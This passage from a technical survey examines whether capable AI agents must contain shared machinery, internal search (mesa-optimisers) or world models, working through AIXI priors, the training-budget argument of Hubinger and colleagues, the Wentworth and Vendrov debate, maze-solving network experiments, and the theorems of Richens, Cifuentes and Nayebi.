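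In prediction, a poor choice of language adds only a fixed number of errors, because the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that there is no such limit for agents that act. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

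Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. A suitable language makes this environment simple enough to dominate the weighting. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold *ε*. It never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out. A predictor, by contrast, sees the correct answer whatever it guesses.

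The same trick undermines a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. For every computable policy, some description language puts its score within *ε* of the maximum. If Altair's filter weighted environments by description length in such a language, a policy that does nothing could pass both the regret test and the length test.

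Requiring short translations to and from an ordinary language does little to exclude such languages. Running ordinary programs on Leike and Hutter's rigged machine takes only about log₂(1/*ε*) extra bits, or 7 bits for a threshold of 0.01. Translating in the other direction mainly requires describing the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only shifts the choice to which language counts as "ordinary". They also discuss an attempt to define a natural choice of language by how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it needed does not exist.

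In a newer reply, Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to an *information vantage point*, which is everything an observer can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the phrase "Text of Hamlet" specifies it for someone who knows where to find a copy. They prove that, apart from a small constant, another predictor can outperform universal prediction from a given vantage point only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. The observer can also look up a better language if one is available.

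The theorem is about prediction, so it does not solve the problem that Leike and Hutter's construction poses for agents. The length limit in the compression argument is also meaningful only after one decides what counts as part of the policy, because a policy with web access can be one line long and still depend on a vast patchwork stored elsewhere.

Once the tasks are fixed, the choice of language matters less. Rewriting a policy in another language adds at most the length of one interpreter, however many tasks the policy covers. An interpreter of a few hundred bits adds little to a policy of 200,000 bits.

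### Simple tasks with nothing in common

The main difficulty for the compression argument would remain even if everyone agreed on a language. A formula generalises the earlier comparison of 100 separate solutions with a common core. For *N* tasks, separate solutions of *p* bits each take *Np* bits. A common mechanism takes *S* bits once and then *s* bits per task, or *S* + *Ns* in total. Sharing is therefore shorter when

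*N* > *S*/(*p* − *s*),

provided that *s* is smaller than *p*. With *p* = 200, *s* = 20 and *S* = 9,000, the break-even point is 50 tasks.

| Tasks | Separate solutions (bits) | Common mechanism (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 9,400 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 29,000 |

Weighting tasks by simplicity makes *p* small, but the break-even point depends on *p* − *s*. If the mechanism saved only 10 bits per task instead of 180, the threshold would rise to 900 tasks, and if it saved nothing, sharing would never break even. A small *p* makes sharing harder to justify, because a mechanism can save at most *p* bits per task.

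Simple tasks with no useful overlap are easy to construct. Suppose there are 2²⁰⁰ different yes/no rules for 30-bit inputs, each with a description of about 200 bits. Each rule is far simpler than its table of answers, which has about a billion rows. If 1,000 of these rules are picked at random, any policy that applies them all correctly also identifies which ones were picked. By the counting argument for random answers, this almost always takes about 200,000 bits, which is about the length of a patchwork. The needle functions are a milder case, since a thousand of them can share the instruction "answer 0 except at this point", but each still needs 20 bits for its own point.

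Shared internal structure would become likely if the simplicity weighting applied to whole collections of tasks rather than to each task separately. A single 5,000-bit program that generates 1,000 related tasks would give the collection a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. A typical collection of 1,000 unrelated 200-bit tasks would have a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A world in which a few physical laws produce every task resembles the first case, but environments drawn independently from the universal distribution do not, because one draw gives no information about the next.

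The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues mostly estimate *p*. For one dataset at a time, they add up the lengths of the code for the network's architecture and decompressor, the compressed parameters, and the corrections. Several datasets could share the code, but it is part of the learner rather than what the learner learned. Testing whether the learned parts overlap would require compressing networks for several datasets together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate lengths. Until that is done, the evidence better supports the claim that each dataset is simple than Goldblum and colleagues' statement that real datasets share structure "to a large extent".

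Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, derive a similar threshold to explain why brains and artificial networks develop similar representations. They compare a system that adds a patch for each new environment with one that represents something stable across all environments. If *L*₀ is the length of the patching system before any patches, *L*_inv is the length of the stable model, and each patch adds at least *c*_min bits, then the stable model is shorter beyond

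*E*\* = (*L*_inv − *L*₀)/*c*_min

environments. This is the break-even formula with *s* = 0, because the stable model needs no adjustment for each environment. If the stable model is 9,000 bits longer than the unpatched base and each patch takes 200 bits, the crossover comes at 45 environments.

Dittrich and Kinne give an example with two cues. The first predicts the outcome in one environment and its opposite in another, while the second always predicts it correctly. A system must keep patching its predictions if it relies on the first cue, but not if it relies on the second. The crossover comes later if the patches resemble one another and compress well together. Dittrich and Kinne also expect patching to persist when resources are plentiful, which in Altair's terms means a high length limit *L*.

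But the derivation assumes that a stable model of fixed length exists and works in every environment, and the no-free-lunch objection is that this assumption may not hold. With 1,000 unrelated rules, there is no second cue to find, *L*_inv grows with the number of rules, and the crossover may never happen. The formula cannot establish that a world has stable structure, but where that is already known, it is useful for estimating when sharing begins to help. Experiments on trained networks can measure such thresholds directly.

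### When the input contains the rule

One important exception is that unrelated tasks can share machinery if each input includes the rule for its task. Everitt et al. and Ebtekar et al. both rely on universal machines, which can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. A policy can likewise read a rule and apply it to the rest of the input.

Suppose such an interpreter takes 3,000 bits. It can handle the 1,000 unrelated rules without storing any of them, while the patchwork needs 200,000 bits. In the break-even formula, *S* is 3,000 and *s* is 0, so the interpreter is shorter than the patchwork when there are more than 15 tasks. It also works on rules that nobody had written when the policy was built. Spreadsheet software is an example, since the same program can calculate payrolls and tide tables from the formulas in its cells.

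This does not contradict the counting argument, because the policy gets the missing 200,000 bits from its observations. The tasks share the language in which their rules are written. An interpreter for that language is real shared structure, but it need not contain a world model or compare plans, since it only has to carry out the steps it reads. It also loses its advantage if the input merely names the task, because a policy that receives only "task 417" must already have the rule stored.

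## Many task instances and a policy that searches at run time

An interpreter carries out the steps it reads, but many inputs contain a problem without the steps to solve it. A drawing of a maze, for example, shows the walls and the exit, but the solver has to find the route. A policy that meets many such problems could store a solution to each or search for solutions as it runs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that training will favour search if the problems are varied enough. They call a trained model that runs its own search a *mesa-optimiser*.

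Wentworth restated this 2019 argument, and it is still in use. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a model that faces varied inputs can gain by planning instead of memorising a good output for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a policy without search would need exponentially more parameters as environments become more varied.

### A budget for training

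Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 options to one. They hypothesise that reaching a given standard in an environment always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the policy, or the policy can supply them at run time by searching for good actions.

In their model, an environment has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a policy that can search with *x* bits at run time costs *f*(*x*) of them. Training divides the remainder among the instances, while the search can apply all *x* bits to whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives

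(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. The model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total as large as possible, with *f*(*x*) no larger than *P*.

Suppose *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 20*x*, so the budget allows a search of at most 50 bits.

| Instances | Bits per instance with no search | With a 25-bit search | With a 50-bit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
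| 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Search is a better use of training bits than tuning when there are more than 20 instances. Tuning adds bits to each instance separately, so giving all *N* instances one more bit takes *N* bits of training. Search does the same with 20 bits, however many instances there are. With 10 instances, it is therefore best to use all the training bits for tuning. With 100, the largest search the training budget allows is best, and it gives each instance five times as many bits as tuning alone.

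### What each instance costs the search

The model allows instances that need completely different policies and so have no answers in common, but it assumes that they share a search. It therefore concedes less to the no-free-lunch objection than it first seems to. The cost *f* depends only on *x*, so *f* for a one-bit search is the same whether there are 10 instances or 10 million.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote and defend it on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. They grant that the independence from *N* will not be complete, but they expect the model to hold if environments differ mainly in how much optimisation they need rather than in how hard optimisation is to do.

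The no-free-lunch theorem for search concerns the difficulty of optimisation, and it implies that a search which finds good options quickly must exploit some property of the instance. If the instances do not share that property, training has to provide information about each instance's own property.

A simple extension, which Hubinger and colleagues do not make, allows for this. Replace *f*(*x*) with *ax* + *cNx*, where *a* is the cost per bit of search of the machinery that all instances share, and *c* is the tuning that each instance needs per bit of search. The total per instance becomes

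*P*/*N* + (1 − *c* − *a*/*N*)*x*.

Search pays only if the bracket is positive, which means that *c* must be below 1 and *N* must exceed *a*/(1 − *c*). With *a* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 20 instances to 40. With *c* = 0.9 it is 200, and once *c* reaches 1, no number of instances is enough. (This is the break-even formula for shared machinery, with training effort in place of description length.)

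Even above the threshold, *c* limits the gain from search. If training uses its whole budget for search, each instance receives *P*/(*a* + *cN*) bits, compared with *P*/*N* from tuning alone. Search therefore always gives less than 1/*c* times as many bits as tuning. With 1,000 instances and the same budget as before, tuning alone gives each instance 1 bit, while search gives 50 bits in the original model but only 1.9 when *c* is 0.5.

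Time limits are one reason training may have to supply separate information for each instance. Suppose each instance has about a million options with randomly scattered values, and finding the best one takes 20 bits. If the policy has time to evaluate only about 1,000 options, those evaluations supply 10 bits. The other 10 must come from a hint about which thousandth of the options to try. If every instance needs its own hint, training has to provide 10 of the 20 bits for each instance, so *c* is 0.5. If one rule supplies the hints for all instances, the bits needed to specify that rule count toward *a*, and *c* is zero. A policy with no time to evaluate any options has a *c* of 1, which is equivalent to storing the answer to each instance.

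So search can help even when the instances have nothing useful in common, provided that the policy can evaluate many options and score each one without trying it in the world. A drawing of a maze contains enough information for that. If the input lacked this information, training would have to store a scoring method for each instance, and *c* would rise again.

### Short programs and long searches

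Without a time limit, the policy in this example would need no hints. It could use brute force, scoring every option and returning the best. A brute-force program is very short, and it eventually solves any finite problem whose options it can score. AISafety.info quotes the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who interprets the no-free-lunch theorems similarly. In his view, the problems are trivially easy under worst-case assumptions because brute force already meets the standard, and progress requires the harder task of doing well on average.

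A plan made of 40 yes/no choices has about a trillion versions. At a million evaluations per second, brute force takes up to 13 days. With 60 choices it takes up to 36,000 years, although only one number in the program changes. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns how many evaluations a search needs, and it doesn't limit how short the search program can be. A limit on program length alone can therefore favour search even when the tasks are unrelated. With a limit on running time, the objection applies again, because a faster program needs information about where the good options are, and that information makes the program longer.

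Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a mesa-optimiser is a compressed version of the policy it carries out, since it contains a method for finding good actions instead of a list of them. They expect compression to matter most for tasks with "a broad diversity of details but common high-level features", such as board games, and they doubt that a classifier trained on random noise would benefit from it at all. They therefore come close to stating a premise that the compression argument usually leaves out, which is that the tasks share structure.

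Their example is a single long maze whose route has 10,000 left-or-right turns, so listing them takes about 10,000 bits. A path-finding program of 3,000 bits would be shorter and would also solve every other maze. Training that favours short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver from only one maze.

The budget model gives the opposite answer for this maze. *N* = 1 is far below the threshold of 20 for search, so training should produce a policy that memorises the turns. The two arguments give different results because one counts training effort and the other counts length, so the outcome depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions. The length argument also requires the maze to be part of the input, because a policy that had to store a map would be longer than the list of turns. Even a short maze solver need not search, since a rule to follow the left-hand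 wall is shorter still and works in mazes without loops.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising long descriptions during training favours mesa-optimisers, while penalising running time works against them because it favours heuristics worked out in advance. Their "speculative conjecture" is that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. In 2019, developers typically used far more computing power to train a model than to run it, which also favoured heuristics. Board games were already an exception, and they predict that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

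How often people use a policy also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training improves a model for all its future queries, while search at run time uses compute on each one. Suppose that extra training takes as much compute as a million searches and gives equally good answers. Training then uses less compute in total for a model that will answer ten million queries, but not for one that will answer a thousand. Variety and repetition therefore have opposite effects on the case for search. A navigation device that handles a million different trips has good reason to search, but one that handles a million requests for the same trip should store the route.

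### General-purpose search

Wentworth agrees that generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones is far too slow, but argues that efficient search breaks the problem into smaller parts. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might find a gap in their calendar, pick a shop near where they will be then, and leave the exact route until later. This can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. Thirty yes/no choices allow about a billion plans, but if the choices fall into six independent groups of five, 192 evaluations are enough.

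Wentworth argues that we should expect such a search in trained systems partly because search problems are recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and finding each of those routes is another route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself on all of them, which takes less space than a separate procedure for each. In the budget model, this recursion increases *N*. A single task that breaks into 50 subproblems with different solutions is like 50 instances, so search could save space even if training involved no other task.

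Efficient search usually needs heuristics, though, and heuristics tend to be specialised. If every problem needed its own heuristics, *c* would be large. Wentworth replies that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is to relax the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints, solving the easier version and using the result to guide the original search.

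In a maze on a grid, for example, the search can ignore the walls and count the squares between any position and the exit. Removing walls never makes the shortest route longer, so this count is a lower bound on the steps remaining. Once the search has found a complete route of 30 steps, it can discard any partial route that has used 20 steps and is still 12 squares away. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses estimates like this to decide where to look next. The method works on many kinds of problem, so most of it belongs in *a*. But it needs constraints to ignore, and if every complete route had an independent random score, there would be no easier version of the problem to solve.

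Even a heuristic that a policy has to learn may serve many goals. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, whatever the destination, and a busy person can start planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema by looking for free time. Wentworth thinks heuristics usually depend on the environment rather than the goal, because different goals in the same environment are subject to the same limits on time, money and speed.

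Sharing an environment across instances can lower *c* enough to make search worthwhile. Suppose that learning the heuristics for one environment takes 5 bits of tuning per bit of search. If every instance came from a different environment, *c* would be 5 and search would never be worthwhile. If 100 goals share one environment, *c* falls to 0.05 and the threshold is about 21 instances, which that environment alone exceeds.

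This is a good argument that *c* is small in a world like ours, but it depends on problems splitting into nearly independent parts, having constraints that a search can usefully ignore, and sharing bottlenecks across different goals. Tasks drawn at random from all possible tasks would have none of these properties. Wentworth also expects an efficient search to store solutions to common subproblems, so even his general-purpose search would be partly a patchwork.

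In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added a reason that does not depend on length. Agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they cannot have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, they are under direct pressure to be general. Ruthenis sees something similar in machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that the point was important and missing from the post.

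The argument from many task instances is strong against lookup tables but weaker as an argument for search, because a simple rule such as following the left-hand wall of a maze can also work in new situations. New situations must also resemble old ones in some way, or success in the old ones would be no evidence of which policies will succeed in the new ones.

### Small weights or short descriptions

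The argument from length has so far relied on the assumption that training favours short descriptions. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects this assumption for modern neural networks. Human programmers often look for the shortest program that solves a problem, because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov argues that, with no limit on computing power, the shortest program is usually some kind of explicit search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order and may be the shortest sorting program of all.

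Training a neural network, by contrast, looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within a fixed budget of memory and, say, 50 sequential steps. Run-time search uses computing power and memory that a better set of heuristics could have used.

*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, points out that conventional transformers also lose some of the saving in length. Their layers do not share weights, so a subroutine that the search uses at ten stages must be stored ten times. If a method of scoring plans takes 500 bits, ten copies take 5,000.

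Vendrov's objection about small weights concerns *weight decay*, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero. He thinks that weight decay is why large networks generalise, and that it gives no particular advantage to short programs. He argued in the comments on Wentworth's post that if good networks had short descriptions, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they had managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed.

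Bushnaq found this evidence unconvincing. A network with half its directions free to vary would already occupy a very large region of parameter space, and those directions need not correspond to individual parameters that an engineer could remove. His own calculations suggested that this region is larger when a network uses fewer and smaller independent features. The region's size looked to him like a measure of complexity, though he was not sure it was Kolmogorov complexity.

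Bushnaq (2025) later developed the idea into a theorem in *From SLT to AIT*. It concerns an idealised learner that starts with all parameter settings equally likely and updates on the data. If a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the settings compute nearly the same function, that function has a description length of 100 bits. The learner's total prediction error then exceeds the function's by at most 100 bits, plus a small tolerance for each data point. The bound holds even if later inputs differ from earlier ones.

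Volume in parameter space is therefore a kind of description length, but in a language determined by the network's architecture. To support the compression argument, the result would also need to show that functions with short programs have short descriptions in this language. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for some architectures. He expected to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but found it harder than he had thought.

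Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects small weights to short programs directly. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision *δ*. For a function *f* with a long shortest program, the smallest possible weight norm (a measure of the total size of the weights *θ*) satisfies

min ‖*θ*‖ₚᵖ / *δ*ᵖ ≈ *K*(*f*)/log₂ *K*(*f*).

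A function whose shortest program is a million bits long needs a norm of about 50,000 on this scale. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight's position among all the zeros carries far more information than its value. Since the right-hand side grows with *K*(*f*), the network with the smallest weights also has nearly the shortest description.

This supports Bushnaq's reply for looped networks, but the theorem describes the best possible network, not the one that training finds. Musat also found that when weights are drawn independently at random, as networks get wider, either almost none have small weights or almost none ever produce an output. The theorem about small weights therefore does not establish Wentworth's claim that compact policies fill more of parameter space.

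By contrast, Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, which have no loops, and found that a weighted version of the norm tracks the size of the smallest circuit for a function. The match is loose, since the resulting circuit could be as large as the square of the minimum size. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with almost no added length, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition. Jacot notes that preferring small circuits works badly when running time far exceeds description length, and a long search is an extreme example.

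So small weights can favour search or count against it, depending on the kind of network. Vendrov's objection is most convincing for networks that must answer in a single pass. It is weaker for the many current models that write out intermediate steps first, which Musat treats as another form of looping. Vendrov became much more inclined to expect something like A* after reading Wentworth's points about heuristics and recursion. He still rejected the argument from compactness, and thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks.

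### What networks learn from mazes

Vendrov had already made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. If no shortcut exists, search needs little or no more computing power than the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to select a policy that searches.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a looped network that earlier researchers had trained on 9 × 9 mazes. The network can run for more iterations on harder problems, and with 3,000 iterations it solved every test maze of the same type, up to 99 × 99. A network that had only memorised its training mazes could not have done this.

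The network seems to have learned an approximate version of dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends one by one until only the route is left. Its output matched this method on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling cannot remove loops, and the network failed in the same way on mazes with loops, which had not appeared in training. When the starting square had more than one open neighbour, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them.

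Dead-end filling is a borderline case of internal search, because it narrows down the possible routes as it runs but never compares them. The network clearly reuses machinery across mazes, but that machinery is fitted to what the training mazes had in common, including the absence of loops, so it is not the solver of all mazes that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks with even a small share of looped mazes, the networks did far better on loops, though the researchers could not identify the method these networks used.

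Less information can help a maze solver. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) compared neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on small mazes. A network given the entire maze solved the small ones but failed completely at 100 × 100. A simpler network, given only limited observations and its own previous action, succeeded at both sizes. It had no full map for planning a route, so its success is better evidence for a short local rule than for search.

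Rajabpour and colleagues suggest comparing networks with programs on harder tasks that a policy can solve only by keeping a stack or a queue (two kinds of ordered list) in memory. They expect neural networks to have trouble learning these structures. Breadth-first search, which explores a maze outwards from the start, uses a queue to store the places it has yet to visit, so these tasks would come closer to testing whether training can produce a policy that searches.

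## One environment with many goals

An agent that stays in one environment can learn how it works and use that knowledge for every goal. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a competent agent must do this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at enough goals in one environment, an observer can work out how the environment responds to each action from what the agent would do under different goals.

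The good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for a similar claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The environment in the 2025 theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with probability *P*, which does not change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other.

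A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a room eventually or to get a particular outcome on the next step. A goal's depth *n* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance, where *δ* is the agent's failure rate.

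Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 30% of its pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices. The experimenter sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and get through at most *k* times
- raise its right arm, then push the door ten times and get through more than *k* times

The robot returns to the door after each push. Its first movement commits it to one of the two options, so it should pick the more likely one.

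| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at *k* = 3, the median number of successes. The median is always within one of the mean, so the experimenter can estimate the probability as (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at *k* = 30 and the estimate improves to 0.295. The experimenter needs only the robot's first movement, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

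An imperfect robot gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. In general, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each push adds two subgoals, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. For the sticky door, the bound is 0.048 at a failure rate of 0.1 and 0.145 at a failure rate of 0.9. So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it can do so on deep enough goals.

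Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on only one push in 1,000, the bound at the same depth would be about 0.003 for a perfect agent. That is three times the probability of the door opening, so the agent could treat the door as permanently stuck.

Agents with only immediate goals need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals about the next state does not constrain any transition probability. Such a policy only has to pick the best action for each goal. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so one could not infer the effects from the choices.

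### Testing the extraction procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount.

With goals of depth 10, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Deeper goals helped little for the least experienced agents because those agents had learned little about the environment. In 500 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times.

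Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extraction still worked, as long as average performance was good. However, the agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone when the agent has one. It does not test the more surprising prediction that an agent built without a world model will acquire one.

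*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that general agents do not perform equally well on all goals. It therefore seeks guarantees for individual transitions, based on the agent's performance on goals that involve them. An agent that is good with doors and bad with stairs may then have an accurate model of doors only. This picture of competence is more realistic, and it allows for a world model with large gaps.

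### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that flips a fair coin between two options succeeds at least half as often as one that always picks the better option, so it could achieve a failure rate of one half while ignoring the environment. Below that threshold, an agent must favour the better option whenever the gap between the two is large enough, and the experimenter can look for the point where its preference changes. Allowing random choice loosens the bound. For the sticky door, with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from 0.048 to about 0.074.

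The same bound holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in, including the extreme case where every state looks alike. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent can meet them by wandering at random until it happens to take the right action in the right place. The agent needs skill only at the first step, when it has to judge which option is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to meet the goals quickly.

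The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know any transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most three successes in ten pushes" covers many possible sequences. Each simpler goal allows only two, such as one success or *j* failures in a row. At the sticky door, three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance. A perfect robot prefers three failures to one success, but prefers one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that the probability of success on each push is between 0.276 and 0.318.

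### Low regret on average

Both theorems require the agent to do reasonably well on every goal in some set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret and also allows random choices.

The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The *margin*, which is the distance of each probability from one half, is then 0.25. If the agent picks the worse option with probability *w*, its chance of success is 0.75 − 0.5*w*, and its regret as a share of the best achievable chance is 2*w*/3. An average regret of 0.05 on such bets means the agent picks the worse option at most 7.5% of the time.

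To extract a model from a random policy, the experimenter records how often it bets on "more than *k*" at each value of *k* and adds up these probabilities. For the perfect robot, the sum is 3, which gives the same estimate of 0.25 as before. Nayebi's Theorem 1 covers agents in fully visible environments. If *r* is the average regret over all transitions and values of *k*, and *n* is now the number of attempts, the average error is at most

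*t*/√*n* + *r*/*c* + a term that shrinks like 1/*n*,

where *t* = √((1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)) and *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) for any margin *γ* between 0 and one half. The term *t*/√*n* allows for bets so close that a wrong choice costs almost nothing. The term *r*/*c* allows for mistakes on clearer bets.

With a margin of 0.25, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* is about 0.67. If the average regret is 0.05, the main terms are as follows:

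| Goal depth (attempts) | Close bets | Mistakes on clear bets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

Greater depth removes the error from close bets but not the error from mistakes. Changing the margin can reduce the latter slightly, but never below the average regret.

These bounds are less informative in environments with more states. With two states, the average transition probability is 0.5, so an average error of 0.09 implies real knowledge of the transitions. With 20 states, the average probability is 0.05, so guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05. An agent that knew nothing about such an environment and always bet on the lower count would also have an average regret of about 0.05 for large *n*. Low average regret is therefore weak evidence of a world model when most of the tests have the same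 answer.

Nayebi's theorems for partly hidden environments address this by assuming that each of the two bets is clearly right on some share of the tests. If that share is small, the guarantee is still weak, so the weights on the tasks matter here too, even though the tasks all share an environment.

### What memory has to hold

An agent that cannot see the whole state may need to remember what happened earlier. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both corridors must bet the same way in both. Its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two corridors add up to one, so its average regret is at least one third.

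Nayebi generalises this to any mixture of cases. Suppose the memory fails to separate some pairs of histories that call for clearly opposite bets, and these pairs make up a share *q* of the tests. The average regret is then at least *qc*/2. With a margin of 0.25 and *q* = 0.3, this lower bound is 0.1, so if an agent's average regret is below 0.1, such pairs must make up less than 30% of its tests.

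A single bet reveals only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. To recover the probability, the experimenter can offer a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Repeating this at different lottery odds shows where the agent switches from one to the other, which gives an estimate of the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

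In all these theorems, the agent receives a goal or a question. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history and have to infer the task. Their knowledge of the environment must be in memory, since the input does not identify the task.

#### Blocks of tests and modular information

Nayebi's Corollary 3 concerns tests that fall into separate blocks. For a household robot, one block might concern whether the stove is on and another whether the front door is locked. If block *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the tests, the share of confused cases within it is at most

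2*r*/(*pᵢc*).

With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, the limit is 6% for a block that makes up half of the tests and 30% for one that makes up a tenth. As regret approaches zero, the memory must keep all the clear distinctions that each block tests. Nayebi calls this *informational modularity*.

The name suggests more separation than the corollary proves. A robot that tracks one yes/no fact about the stove and one about the door needs four distinguishable memory states. It could store them as two yes/no entries or as a single number from 1 to 4. The corollary allows either arrangement, so it gives no reason to expect separate components or common machinery for the two blocks.

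#### When two agents' memories match

Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two competent agents must have the same memory *up to invertible recoding*, meaning that a fixed dictionary translates the states of one into the states of the other. The conditions are that both agents' regret approaches zero, that the tests can expose every relevant difference between histories, and that neither memory contains distinctions beyond those that matter for clear bets.

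Most of the convergence depends on assuming that the memories contain nothing beyond what low regret requires. A robot with low regret must remember whether the stove is on, but it may also remember the colour of the kettle. A limit on description length might discourage such extra details, but Nayebi assumes they are absent and does not derive this from training. Even agents with perfectly matched memories could compute their actions in different ways.

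### Why the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply

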